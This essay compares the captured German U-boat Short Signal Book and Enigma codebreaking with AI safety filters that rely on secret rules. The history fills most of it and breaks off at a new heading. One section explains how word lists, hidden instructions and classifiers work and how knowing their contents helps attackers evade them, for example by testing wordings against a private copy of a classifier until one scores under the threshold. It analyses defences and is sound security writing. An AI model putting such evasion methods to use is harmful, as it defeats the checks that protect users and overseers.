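# The captured Short Signal Book and AI safety filters that depend on secret rules

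## Codes, ciphers, filters and what has to stay secret

The Short Signal Book (in German, *Kurzsignalheft*) was a codebook that the German navy issued to its submarines, the U-boats, during the Second World War. It turned standard reports, such as the sighting of a convoy, into groups of a few letters that a boat could radio quickly. On 9 May 1941 the Royal Navy captured a copy from the submarine U-110. Later that year the Germans came to believe that the book's method of giving meeting points at sea was compromised, and they replaced it with one that disguised positions before transmission. The episode is relevant to companies that run AI systems. These companies use checks to block dangerous requests and answers, and they often keep secret the banned words, the written instructions and the trained models used to judge them. If such a check works only while outsiders don't know what is in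 it, how much protection is left once they find out, and how much work would it take to restore the rest?

### Codes, ciphers and keys

Cryptographers distinguish codes from ciphers, though in ordinary speech the two words mean much the same thing. A code replaces units of meaning, such as words or whole phrases, and both sides need a book that lists the replacements. A cipher changes letters, regardless of what they mean, by a procedure that a key controls. The simplest cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places down the alphabet. Moving the letters is the procedure, and the number of places is the key. With the key 3, "convoy" becomes "frqyrb"; with the key 5, it becomes "htsatd".

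U-boats used a code and then a cipher on top of it. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Kurzsignale on German U-boats*, which follows the 1944 edition of the Short Signal Book, gives the example of a radio operator reporting a convoy of 16 to 20 steamers. The book lists that phrase as 0516. The operator adds a number from a table, looks up the result in a second volume and finds the letters ZLDP. The operator then types ZLDP into the Enigma, a cipher machine, and transmits the output, QRLZ. A British listener who had the book but could not undo the Enigma step would have only four meaningless letters.

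The Enigma looked like a typewriter with lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard and a row of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit a lamp beneath a letter. The rotors moved as the operator typed, so the same key could light a different lamp the next time. Which lamp lit also depended on how the operator had set up the machine, including the choice and order of rotors, their starting positions and the plugboard connections. These settings were the cipher key. Wilcox (2024), in *Solving the Enigma*, a US National Security Agency history, describes the printed lists that gave every operator the settings for the day. A recipient with the same settings typed in the cipher letters and read off the original message.

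Someone with an Enigma machine but the wrong settings got nonsense. In the 1930s, mathematicians at the Polish cipher bureau worked out the wiring of the German army's model and had a factory build copies, but they could not read the messages until they found ways to recover the settings. There were too many possible settings to guess. In Crypto Cellar Research's *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), a US Navy report with some later material, American analysts calculated that the German navy's four-wheel Enigma, introduced after the capture of U-110, could encipher a single message in about 9 × 10²² ways.

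### Cribs and direction finding

Codebreakers got round that number with cribs, which are stretches of the original text that they know or assume to be in the message. O'Reilly's *Appendix I. Cribs, Menus, and Bombe Set-Up*, which belongs to the same history as Wilcox's account, gives the example of a German shore station that sent a message at seven every morning beginning "The weather in the Bay of Biscay will be". Anyone who intercepted that message had the cipher letters and a good idea of the words behind them, but still had to find the setting that connected the two.

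The mathematician Alan Turing designed a machine, the bombe, to find the key. The bombe ran through the rotor settings and ruled out every one at which the assumed words could not have produced the intercepted letters. Wilcox writes that an addition by Turing's colleague Gordon Welchman cut the candidates from thousands to a few, which staff could try on a copy of the Enigma. The crib was nearly as useful as the key itself because it let the codebreakers recognise wrong keys quickly.

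Cribs came from the senders' habits. A clerk who sent the same message in two systems, one of which the British could already read, supplied a crib for the other. A US Navy report reproduced by Crypto Cellar Research lists this practice and the constant repetition of standard phrases among the four main German blunders. A defence can depend on the secrecy of information that its owner never thought to protect. For example, the wording of weather reports helped to break the cipher, though nobody in the German navy would have treated it as secret.

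Even if nobody could read a U-boat's messages, its radio transmissions could reveal its position. If two stations on shore each take a bearing on the same signal, the lines cross at the boat. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of radio direction finding, so the only remedies are to keep silent or to be brief. Older equipment needed about a minute to take a bearing. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, an experienced operator could send a short signal in about 20 seconds. Newer Allied sets, known as "Huff-Duff", could cope with transmissions this short. The historian Ralph Erskine (1999) writes that fear of direction finders on the Allied coasts was also a reason for another type of short signal, for which the Germans used a signal book originally designed for flags.

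The main purpose of the Short Signal Book was to shorten messages, which it would have done even if the enemy had a copy. The Germans used the Enigma machine to conceal what the messages said. Still, they evidently thought an enemy could make use of the book, because they printed it in red ink that dissolved in water so that a crew in danger of capture could destroy it by throwing it overboard.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

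In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a teacher of German in Paris, argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that armies should not depend on codebooks like the Short Signal Book. He listed six requirements for a military cipher system. It should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It should not require secrecy, and it should do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The system should also suit the telegraph, be portable, need only one person to work it, and be easy to use under strain.

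Later writers call the second demand Kerckhoffs's principle. It concerns the secrecy of the system's material part, meaning the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to apply it, rather than the secrecy of the key. Kerckhoffs objected to relying on the secrecy of this material because, when a great many people hold a dictionary, any of them may lose it in any engagement they take part in, even if all of them are loyal. On that ground alone he condemned the French army's code dictionary. He wanted to replace it with a method that military schools could teach openly and France's neighbours were free to copy.

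Some of his contemporaries thought this excessive. They said that orders in war matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher needs to hold out only that long, and changing the key would protect later messages. Kerckhoffs replied that messages often matter for longer than a day, as when the commander of a besieged town writes to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has solved one message, they can read every other message in the same key. He agreed that a changeable key was essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on throughout a long campaign, when accidents could keep it from changing the key in time.

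According to Petitcolas in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the modern version of the principle is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and its designers should consider everything else to be public knowledge. Designers don't have to publish a design, but they should work as if the enemy already had it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later condensed this into what cryptographers call Shannon's maxim, which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) quote in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* as "The enemy knows the system being used".

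A key is better to keep secret than a design, partly because it is small. One day's Enigma settings fit on a couple of lines of a printed sheet, and Kerckhoffs wanted a key that an officer could memorize. A codebook runs to many pages, and every boat needs a copy.

A key should also be random, because an enemy who knows how its maker thinks can guess part of it. The German clerks who drew up the naval key lists were bad at choosing randomly. US Navy analysts, in a report edited by Crypto Cellar Research, noted that in the sheet for June 1945 no rotor stays in the same position from one setting to the next, although chance would have produced about five such repeats. The clerks presumably felt that repeats looked careless. The analysts estimated that habits like this halved the Allied codebreakers' work. They also observed that German regulations were full of precautions against capture and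 betrayal but made no allowance for codebreaking.

Secrets also differ in how hard they are to replace. The Germans changed the rotor order every two days and the plugs every day, so a captured sheet of settings was useless within weeks. The wiring inside the rotors was fixed, so once the Allies had captured a rotor, its inner secrets were, in the US Navy's phrase, "permanently possessed". A navy can print new settings in an afternoon, but rewiring every rotor in the fleet is much harder, and the Germans never did it.

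Engineers disparagingly call defences that ignore all this "security by obscurity". Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use the phrase for the idea that hiding how a system works helps to protect it. Hall and colleagues point out that this idea is correct as stated, because an attacker who first has to find out how a system works has more to do. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection rather than as one measure among several. This narrower sense is the useful one here, since almost every system keeps something secret and it would be odd to condemn them all.

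### Filters and secret rules

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. A filter is any check that blocks or flags the model's input or output. It may inspect the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before the user sees it, and a company may well use both kinds.

The crudest filter is a word list, which a program uses to block any text containing a forbidden word or phrase. A hidden instruction is text that the company places in front of the user's message before it reaches the model, for example an order to refuse questions about making explosives. The model processes the instruction and the message together, but the user sees only the message. The company relies on the model to follow the instruction, because no separate program enforces it.

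A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that only scores text. Its developers train it on many examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until it gives high scores to the harmful examples and low scores to the harmless ones. It can then score text that wasn't in its training examples. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks text. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, a question about what happens when bleach meets ammonia might score 0.55 and go through. A threshold of 0.5 would block the question, which would stop a would-be poisoner but also a parent who has just mixed the two while cleaning the bath. Unless the classifier separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, any threshold will let some harmful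 text through or block some harmless text.

Any of these filters may be a secret-rule defence, which is a safeguard that works less well, or not at all, once others know its contents. The owner's secrecy does not show that a filter is one, because people also keep things secret that would be harmless to publish. A better test is to ask how much protection would remain if the owner published everything about the filter except any key. A key, in the sense above, is something small and random that the owner could change within hours.

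Take a password. The owner of a website publishes exactly how it stores passwords, how it compares them and how long they must be. An attacker learns all of this and still has to guess the password. If it consists of twelve letters and digits chosen at random, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities. Practically all of the protection remains, so the password check is not a secret-rule defence, even though it has a secret at its centre. Should the password itself get out, the user picks another and the old one is worthless. (A password made from the user's birthday is small and easy to change but hardly random, and does worse for the same reason as the German key lists.)

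A list of banned words is easier to evade once it is public, because anyone who wants the forbidden answer can see which words to avoid and use a synonym, a misspelling or another language. The list still stops people who never looked at it, and they may be most of the people it was ever going to stop. But it has no equivalent of a cipher key. The owner cannot replace the entries with a new random set, because a list meant to catch requests about a certain poison has to contain the words people use for that poison, so a new list would look much like the old one.

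It is harder to say how much a trained classifier depends on secrecy. If its weights and threshold were public, an attacker could run a private copy and try different wordings, unobserved, until one scored below the threshold. This would take more work than reading a published word list, because the weights are a very long table of numbers that doesn't show which phrases will get past the filter. If the training has gone well, the classifier may give a high score to almost any wording of a request that would still get a useful answer, in which case a copy would help the attacker little. How much protection survives publication depends on the particular classifier and how well it resists a patient attacker who knows exactly how it works.

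## What the Short Signal Book did and what its capture gave the British

### One message from sentence to transmission

The phrase that became ZLDP and then QRLZ is only the start of a longer report. In full, the submarine U-999 has sighted a convoy of 16 to 20 steamers at grid square CA 9133. German naval charts divided the sea into large squares with two-letter names, then divided each of those twice more, using two digits each time, so six characters placed a ship to within a few miles. (The example leaves out the disguise that boats applied to positions from later in 1941.) Cipher Machines and Cryptology turns the report into a signal with the 1944 edition of the Short Signal Book:

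| Part of the report | Number in the book | After adding 0384 | Letters | After the Enigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy of 16 to 20 steamers | 0516 | 0890 | ZLDP | QRLZ |
| Square CA 90 | 4545 | 4829 | OYAK | ATMG |
| 133 | 8152 | 8436 | WIKW | SFPR |
| U-999 | none | none | LQX | ODT |

The operator gives the position in two parts, CA 90 and 133, which together make 9133. The operator then adds the key number, 0384, digit by digit without carrying, so 6 plus 4 would make 0. The signature LQX comes from a separate list of boats.

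The Enigma already has the day's settings, but the operator still needs a starting position for the rotors. The operator picks one from a booklet that lists each position beside a three-letter group. The group in this case is RDF, which the operator sends unenciphered so that the recipient can look up the position in the same booklet. The whole transmission is an opening signal that marks the type of message, then RDF, fifteen enciphered letters and RDF again. Written out in German, with numbers spelled out because the Enigma had no number keys, the report would have taken about 70 letters.

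The earlier editions required less work from operators. Crypto Cellar Research's *R.I.P. 401* (1944), the US Navy's report on German naval ciphers, describes 1940 and 1941 editions that gave the letters directly, with no numbers or addition. On 26 March 1943, for instance, U-154 reported its position with KDZS ("my position is"), MCGW (subsquare 88 of square BE) and the signature BL. The Enigma enciphered these ten letters as PAKE TKPT CS.

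*Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) describes a book of about 120 pages, arranged by subjects such as enemy sightings, positions, numbers and times. It was a one-part code, with both the meanings and the letter groups in order, so one volume served for encoding and decoding. But the group for "square AB" stood next to the group for "square AC", so anyone who had worked out the first could make a good guess at the second. The book's designers would have shuffled the groups if they had wanted the book itself to keep secrets.

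The groups also contained a check against bad reception. In a four-letter group, the step from the first letter to the second is the same as the step from the third to the fourth. In ZLDP, for example, both steps are twelve places, counting from Z round to the start of the alphabet to reach L. If static drowned out one letter, the recipient could work it out from the other three. The 1940 edition used three-letter groups with a similar rule.

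The Germans still relied on Enigma for secrecy. The added number in the 1944 edition would have made the book provide some concealment too, but Crypto Cellar Research notes that the Allies captured that edition before it came into force.

### The boarding of U-110

At about noon on 9 May 1941, U-110 torpedoed two ships of a convoy south-west of Iceland. The escorts dropped depth charges and forced the submarine to the surface within about half an hour. They then opened fire, and the crew jumped into the sea. The boarding party had orders to seize all books and anything that looked important, according to the escort commander's report, 3rd Escort Group's *Capture of U-110* (1941).

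The officer in charge, Sub-Lieutenant David Balme, took eight men across in an open boat. *Boarding Primrose* (Balme, 1941) describes a deserted control room with the lights on and books scattered about. The men formed a chain and passed up every book that wasn't obviously light reading, including some navigational works that proved of little use. In the radio room, the telegraphist found something like a typewriter, still plugged in. He pressed a few keys, thought the results peculiar and sent the machine up the hatch.

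The Short Signal Book's soluble ink did not keep it from the British, because the submarine was dry inside and nobody had thrown the book overboard. Balme supposed that the crew had expected the boat to sink at once. The prisoners did not know that anyone had boarded it. U-110 sank the next morning while a British destroyer was towing it. Some later accounts say the British sank it on purpose to hide the capture, but the 3rd Escort Group report, dated the same day, describes the loss as "a bitter blow".

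The papers reached Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 13 May. Erskine reproduces a list of captured documents that Frank Birch, the head of its naval section, drew up in June 1944. The list gives the Short Signal Book from U-110 as the 1940 edition, which was for U-boats only, with the remark "With this we began to read the U-Boat short signals".

That remark overstates the book's power, because the British still had to break the Enigma encryption. But the same haul included two tables of rotor positions for use with the book, instructions for the machine, and the Enigma settings for April and June. The April settings let the British read a month of old messages, of which they had previously solved only nine days' worth. The June settings were more valuable because they had not yet come into force. At about the same time, the British took another copy of the general June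 settings from a German weather ship, the *München*. When June began, Bletchley could decipher naval messages within hours and look up any short signals in the book.

U-110 had carried tables for disguising the letters at the head of an ordinary message, which told the recipient where to set the rotors. The German navy replaced these tables on 15 June, 33 days after they reached Bletchley, but the British had captured the rest of the June settings and could use them to rebuild the new tables from the messages themselves. Their method relied on EINS, the German word for "one", which appeared in about 90 per cent of genuine messages. Staff enciphered EINS at each of 16,900 rotor positions and searched the day's traffic for the results. Some matches were chance, but about one in four gave the true starting position of a message and with it a few entries in the new tables.

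The June settings expired at the end of the month, and those for July, which the British took from a second weather ship, the *Lauenburg*, expired a month later. But the codebreakers could still use what they had learned from two months of reading messages. Before the captures, they had seen so little deciphered text that the naval section's "certain" cribs were a standing joke among them. According to Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, they had enough insight by the beginning of August 1941 to break the main naval cipher without captured settings.

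### How a codebook helped to break the Enigma

A bombe could test a crib only if the codebreakers gave it the exact letters that the operator had typed into the Enigma. In a short signal, those letters were code groups. Without the book, the British might know that a U-boat was reporting a convoy but not that the operator had typed CKSA. With it, they could turn a guess about a message's meaning into a guess about its letters. The Germans used the book mainly to keep messages short, but it helped the British find the secret Enigma settings on which German security depended.

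The crib also had to be long enough. American analysts calculated the length needed by a codebreaker who knew the order of the rotors but not the plugboard connections or the starting position. That leaves about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ possible settings. A wrong setting has roughly a 1 in 26 chance of producing the right letter at any point in the crib, so each letter of the crib cuts the possibilities by a factor of about 26. According to Crypto Cellar Research, fourteen letters reduce them to about one. If the codebreaker also knows the plugboard connections, four letters are enough.

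Weather reports supplied cribs of nearly this length. U-boats encoded their observations with a companion to the Short Signal Book, the weather short signal book (*Wetterkurzschlüssel*), before enciphering them on the Enigma. Each letter stood for one element of the weather, such as the air temperature or the direction and height of the swell. A station on shore deciphered and decoded the report and passed it to a central weather office, which broadcast the data to shipping in a different and weaker cipher. The British had been reading that cipher since February 1941. They could take the U-boat's weather data from the broadcast and use a copy of the weather book to turn it back into the letters that the boat's operator had typed.

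Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, gives an invented example of the next step. The codebreakers work out that a report must have read ZYRQSOVKVQM, and the message they have intercepted is KQJMUAUJSZL. When they write one above the other, S pairs with U, V with U and V with S, each in a different place. The Enigma worked both ways, so at any setting where S became U, U also became S. The three pairs therefore form a closed loop. The bombe could discard any rotor setting at which no plugboard connection allowed the loop to close, which removed a great many wrong settings.

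Sale admits that it rarely went so well. He tried more than 50 starting positions before finding one that gave a strong example. In wartime the British also needed the U-boat's correct location, and the German operators often got the weather letters wrong or out of order. Hundreds of intercepts might come in before one gave the bombe enough to work on.

Accounts differ a little on how the British got the first edition of the weather book. Birch's list records its capture from the *München* on 9 May 1941 and its arrival at Bletchley on 10 May. That leaves very little time for the journey, and most histories date the capture to 7 May. Cipher Machines and Cryptology adds that the British also captured a weather book from the *Lauenburg*, but Birch lists only the July settings from that ship. Neither disagreement affects how long the book was useful, because that depends on when the first copy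 reached the codebreakers.

### The Germans replace the weather book twice

The German navy withdrew and replaced the first edition on 20 January 1942, 255 days after a copy reached Bletchley. On 1 February the Atlantic U-boats switched to the four-rotor Enigma and a separate set of keys, which the British called Shark. Bletchley could not read Shark messages for more than ten months.

The codebreakers had worked out the wiring of the new machine's extra rotor in December 1941, before the U-boats adopted it for Shark, but they lacked cribs and had too few bombes to compensate. A three-rotor bombe needed about 17 hours to test a crib on 60 rotor orders if the fourth rotor stood still in a known position. Erskine calculates that the same test would have taken 442 hours if the position was unknown.

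The second edition of the weather book came from U-559, which British forces forced to the surface off Port Said on 30 October 1942. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier went aboard with Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, and got the books out. Fasson and Grazier drowned when the submarine suddenly sank. Erskine thinks they had gone back for equipment, almost certainly a four-rotor Enigma. The Admiralty had ordered crews to make every effort to capture one, although Bletchley no longer needed it.

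The books did not reach the codebreakers until 24 November, and nobody knows why they took so long. After hundreds of bombe runs, the codebreakers found that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the new machine work like the old three-rotor one. According to Sale, the U-boats did this because the shore stations that received the reports still had three-rotor machines. The day's other messages used the same rotor order and plugboard connections, so after solving a weather report, the codebreakers had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read them.

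Bletchley broke back into Shark on 13 December and sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats the same day. Hugh Alexander, who ran the section working on Shark, later dated the end of the blackout to 7 November. Erskine considers this a mistake, and the earlier date would mean the codebreakers succeeded before they had the books. He suggests Alexander was thinking of the date of the earliest messages they went back and read. Erskine estimates that intelligence from Shark probably helped save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December and January alone.

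The second edition stayed in use until 10 March 1943, so its exposure time was 106 days from its arrival at Bletchley, or 131 from the boarding of U-559. When the codebreakers learned that the change was coming, they warned the Admiralty that they might be unable to read U-boat messages for months.

The codebreakers were reading the signals again within nine days. Fasson and Grazier had also brought out a Short Signal Book, which the Germans had not replaced. This was the 1941 edition. Erskine once gives it the catalogue number of the copy from U-110, but Birch's list shows that they were different books. The codebreakers turned from weather reports to the signals that U-boats sent when they sighted a convoy. The British knew a good deal about their own convoys, and they used direction finding to work out which one a U-boat had probably seen.

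Sale uses intercepts he created for the film *Enigma* to show how the British built such a crib. A U-boat sights a convoy at grid square BD 1491, steering 70 degrees at 10 knots. The British look up each item in the captured book and get CKSA KAFV MWZJ QKDX QRZA. They leave out the two-letter signature because they don't know which boat sent the signal. This gives them a twenty-letter crib, if they have the position, course and speed right.

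The British also captured the booklet of starting positions from U-559, including an issue that would not take effect until December 1942. With this booklet, the codebreakers could use the three unenciphered letters at the head of a short signal to find where the operator had started the rotors. They could then line up several signals from the same day and combine their guesses about each. This helped because real cribs were often much shorter than Sale's, sometimes only a few letters of a group.

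The British first succeeded with the traffic of 16 March, when U-615 had sent a short signal. Erskine cites an American log that dates the solution to 18 March, while his shorter account puts the return to Shark on the 19th. Between 10 March and 30 June they solved the traffic of 90 days out of 112, mostly with cribs from convoy sightings. Some solutions came a week or more late, too late to be useful, and the British did not break the traffic of 2 June 1943 until June 1945.

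The blackout of 1942 had lasted 315 days. That time the Germans changed the weather book, the machine and the keys within a fortnight, and the British had no other source of cribs for the new system. In March 1943 the Germans changed the weather book but kept the Short Signal Book in service, although the British had taken both from the same submarine. Erskine does not link either change of weather book to a suspicion of capture, so the Germans may have had no particular reason to connect the two books.

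The new weather book did not stay secret either. Once the British had a day's settings, they could read the weather reports along with everything else, and Sale points out that they could use those reports to reconstruct the new book without capturing a copy. They were still getting cribs from the Short Signal Book at the end of June, at least 218 days after it reached Bletchley.

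## Whether the capture caused the change in how meeting points were given

The usual account of the change rests on *Seizing the Enigma*, by the historian David Kahn. It mentions the capture of the Short Signal Book alongside the Germans' later belief that the book's way of giving meeting points was compromised, and it credits the replacement to codebreakers in the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service. The Germans could have made the change because of the capture only if they knew of it or at least suspected it, and what they wrote at the time suggests that they were worried about something else.

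### What the Germans knew about U-110

The crew of U-110 did not know the submarine had been boarded, so they could not have warned anyone. Even if prisoners could send word home using prearranged codes in their letters, these men would have reported that the submarine sank.

In October 1941 the German navy finished an inquiry into whether the British were reading its messages. Among the captured ships that might have given the British an Enigma machine and its papers, Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of a 1985 study by Timothy Mulligan, lists the supply ship *Gedania* and the submarine U-570, which had surrendered in August after an air attack. It does not list U-110, which would have been the most alarming case because the British had found its machine and books intact. The investigators probably didn't know about U-110's capture, though an omission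 is weaker evidence of this than a statement would be.

The Germans could also become suspicious without a capture. In April 1941, a month before the British boarded U-110, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was already worried that someone had compromised his ciphers. After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in late May, another inquiry led to several changes in how the navy used the Enigma.

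### Dönitz's explanations in August and September

Dönitz's war diary is available in English as U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*. In late summer 1941, he was trying to work out why his boats kept missing convoys. On 13 August, after destroyers drove several boats away from a convoy out of Gibraltar, he suspected the escorts had equipment for locating submarines on the surface.

By 21 August a large group of U-boats south-east of Greenland had seen no ships. In U-boat Archive's translation, Dönitz wondered whether convoys were using long-range location gear to steer round the group. He thought this unlikely, because in such clear weather the boats should at least have seen the tops of masts, and presumed that traffic there had stopped. In his 11 September entry, also translated by U-boat Archive, he gave a simpler explanation for another group: aircraft had spotted its patrol line,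 so the enemy could avoid it.

Five days later he noticed that boats on their way to or from their patrol areas were finding most of the convoys, more or less by accident, while boats waiting in fixed lines often found nothing. In U-boat Archive's version of the entry, he presumes that the enemy knows where the lines are "by methods as yet undiscovered by us". His reasoning was good, because location gear on the escorts should have helped convoys avoid boats in passage too, whereas someone who had learned the German plans would know only about the lines.

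In the same entry, Dönitz explained the new way of giving positions. To keep the patrol areas secret, the navy had recently cut the number of people who knew about U-boat operations, begun enciphering grid references and restricted the key to departments that could not do without it. He thought these measures justified assuming that the enemy could learn nothing about his dispositions from the German communications service, so he put his boats into a fixed line again.

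These precautions would make most sense against a leak within the navy. Before the change, anyone at a naval station who saw a deciphered message could find the U-boat's position on a chart. Enciphering the grid reference separately hid the position from anyone without the extra key. This would also hinder an enemy who could break the Enigma, but it was not an obvious response to the loss of a codebook. On 28 August Dönitz was still having boats report their positions in "brief signals", presumably using the Short Signal Book.

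The diary is limited evidence because Dönitz was writing about patrol areas in general and mentioned neither the Short Signal Book nor any special problem with its meeting points. According to Mulligan, he asked the Naval War Staff in early September whether the enemy had compromised the code, but the diary for the first half of that month has no entry about it. His failure to mention U-110 therefore proves little by itself, but it carries more weight because the October investigators omitted it too. The War Staff, which dealt with cipher security, may have given a fuller reason in its own records.

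### The British submarine in Tarrafal Bay

The War Staff replied to Dönitz on 19 September that a penetration of the cipher "does not come into question", but it authorised more security measures and a full investigation.

On the night of 27 September, U-111 was due to hand over torpedoes to U-68 in Tarrafal Bay, in the Cape Verde Islands. A third boat, U-67, was to transfer a sick man to U-111 the following night but arrived early. A British submarine was also there. U-111 saw it after the torpedo transfer and dived, and its crew then heard two torpedoes explode. U-67 collided with the British submarine and had to go home with a buckled bow. Dönitz feared for a while that he had lost a boat.

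He thought it unlikely that a British submarine would be in such an isolated place by accident. He told the War Staff that "either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved". The British had read a message in which U-111 arranged the meeting, and the Admiralty had sent HMS *Clyde* to attack.

The navy was already enciphering grid references by then, so the ambush cannot have caused that change. Disguising the grid reference also could not have kept this meeting secret, because U-111 had named the bay in its message.

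### The report of 24 October

Dönitz's complaint made the investigation more urgent. Rear Admiral Erhard Maertens, who had headed the navy's communications service since June, was responsible for it. His subordinate, Captain Ludwig Stummel, was responsible for Enigma's security. The service's radio reconnaissance section employed between 5,000 and 6,000 people, mostly to intercept Allied signals and try to break Allied codes. It had a much smaller staff to protect German codes.

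Both men had defended the Enigma before. In 1940 Stummel investigated several losses and reported that the system would remain secure even if the enemy obtained some of its parts. He also relied on soluble ink and frequent changes of key. When Dönitz asked that year about the sinking of U-13, Maertens replied that the British could have profited only if four unlikely things had all happened, including the crew failing to destroy the machine or change its settings and the ink failing to dissolve. He thought the combination impossible. But these failures are likely to go together, because a crew that abandons ship in a panic leaves both the machine and the books behind, as the crew of U-110 did a year later.

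For the new report, the War Staff collected four cases that suggested the British might be reading German messages, then looked for the most likely source of British knowledge in each.

One was a British message that the Germans had intercepted on 6 September. It showed U-boats in the southern Atlantic while they were still on their way there and, it seemed, before they had broken radio silence. The investigators compared it with other British summaries of U-boat positions, which they could attribute to direction finding and to sightings by ships and aircraft. They also found that the three boats had radioed their positions west of Spain and that one had sunk a Dutch tanker on the way, so the British could have inferred that the boats were heading for the southern Atlantic.

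Another case was a British order of 17 September that sent merchant ships along routes on either side of St Paul Rocks, between the North and South Atlantic. The routes seemed to take account of where U-boats were patrolling. Dönitz had already used what was apparently the same order to choose a patrol line for U-108 on 24 September. The investigators again attributed British knowledge to sightings, air reconnaissance and direction finding, along with "most exacting and businesslike staff work".

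Direction finding could not account for Tarrafal Bay, because it cannot show where a boat will meet another several days later. Maertens recognised that the British would have tried to disrupt the meeting if they had read U-111's message, but he could not believe they would have bungled such a favourable opportunity if they had broken the cipher. The investigators also thought the British would have sent more than one submarine to trap three U-boats. They decided the submarine had probably been checking places where U-boats might take on supplies.

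In the remaining case, that of the two captured vessels, the investigators accepted that an intact Enigma could in theory let the British read messages as soon as they were sent, but only with the current key documents. They believed the radio operators on both vessels had had time to destroy the most important of these documents. British press reports seemed to confirm this for U-570, and its printed settings would expire at the end of October in any case. Since June, commanders had also altered the printed settings using a secret keyword given to them by word of mouth.

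Maertens was less certain than his conclusion suggests. In an assessment of U-570 completed on 18 October, he wrote that the British could not be reading current messages. On the next page he conceded that they could if they had found the machine and all its key documents untouched. In December Dönitz told the War Staff that a "special source" had confirmed the destruction of U-570's cipher papers. Mulligan suggests that the source may have been letters from prisoners, but he does not rule out that British intelligence planted or allowed the message. The British had in fact found copies of enciphered signals on U-570 with the German originals.

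Even a complete and accurate list of the captured papers would not have settled the question, because Bletchley Park no longer depended on captured settings. The investigators thought the British would have little chance of success without such settings. Rohwer (1979) notes that until 1974 German publications still maintained that the Allies could read German radio traffic only after capturing key material, as in the summer of 1941, and only while that material lasted.

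On 24 October Maertens told Dönitz that his acute disquiet was unjustified and that the cipher did not appear to be broken. The investigators took treason more seriously, because they thought too many people had access to the codes to rule it out, and they knew that Allied agents sent more radio messages whenever a German warship passed through the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The navy limited its new U-boat cipher, Triton (which the British called Shark), to eight naval commands and six flotillas. The digest of Mulligan's study partly credits this restriction for the blackout of 1942. That seems doubtful, because limiting the number of Germans who could read the cipher would not have made it harder to break.

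### Four clues considered one at a time

The investigators gave a plausible explanation for each case. But they were wrong to consider the cases separately, without asking how likely they were to happen together if the British were not reading the messages.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an investigator begins by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the British are reading German messages. Suppose also that the September summary, the submarine in the bay and the shipping order are each three times as likely if the British are doing so. One of these incidents raises the chance to about 14 per cent, and the investigator can reasonably prefer an innocent explanation. If the investigator considers all three together, the chance rises to about 59 per cent. (The loss of U-570 is a different kind of evidence. It gave the British an opportunity, so it is a reason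 to begin with a higher figure.)

This calculation is a little unfair to the Germans because it treats the incidents as independent, when good British direction finding would help to explain both the summary and the shipping order. Counting those two as one piece of evidence gives a chance of about 32 per cent, which is still far too high for a navy to ignore, given what it stood to lose.

Dönitz had further evidence of his own, since all fifteen Allied convoys in October evaded his patrol lines. He accepted the report nonetheless.

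Dönitz raised the question again in early 1943, and Maertens cleared the Enigma once more. This time Maertens had better evidence for another explanation. The Germans had recovered a new type of radar from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam, and papers from French Resistance radio stations showed that agents were reporting when U-boats left port. Dönitz wrote in his diary that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the enemy seemed to be finding his boats mainly by airborne radar. British aircraft were using the radar in the Bay of Biscay, but it could not explain how convoys avoided U-boats in the mid-Atlantic.

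Dönitz replaced Maertens with Stummel that May, for reasons that went beyond cipher security. Stummel also maintained that the Enigma was unbreakable, but in 1944 he persuaded Dönitz to give individual U-boats their own keys. This reduced the number of messages sent in each key, and the Allies broke these keys only for brief periods.

### How the Allies found their own leak

The Allies had the same problem, as the B-Dienst was reading their convoy cipher, Naval Cipher No. 3. After heavy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined the cipher and concluded that the Germans had broken it. According to *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of a US Navy history, they demonstrated this in May and introduced Naval Cipher No. 5 on 10 June.

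Allied investigators had an important advantage over the Germans because they were reading U-boat messages, some of which named the B-Dienst as the source of information about convoys. The British messages in the German inquiry showed what the British knew about U-boats, but the German investigators had to guess how they knew it. Despite their advantage, the Allies found the compromise hard to prove and were slow to act on their suspicions. The new cipher did not solve the problem for long, and by October and November the Allies had shown that it was compromised too.

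### What caused the change of method

The Germans probably changed how they gave positions without knowing about the capture. There is no sign that they knew, and Dönitz recorded a different reason for the change in his diary. He believed that the enemy was discovering his patrol areas, and he wanted fewer people to know them.

The capture may still have helped cause the change indirectly. U-110's papers helped the British read naval messages and route convoys around the U-boats, and these evasions made Dönitz suspicious. But the Enigma settings mattered more for this than the Short Signal Book did, and U-110 was not the only source of settings. Dönitz might well have ordered the same precautions even if the Short Signal Book had gone down with U-110.

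## How positions were disguised afterwards, and how leaked keys were patched

Dönitz wanted fewer people to know where his U-boats were, but their positions were given on a fixed grid printed on the navy's charts.

### Two letters and four digits

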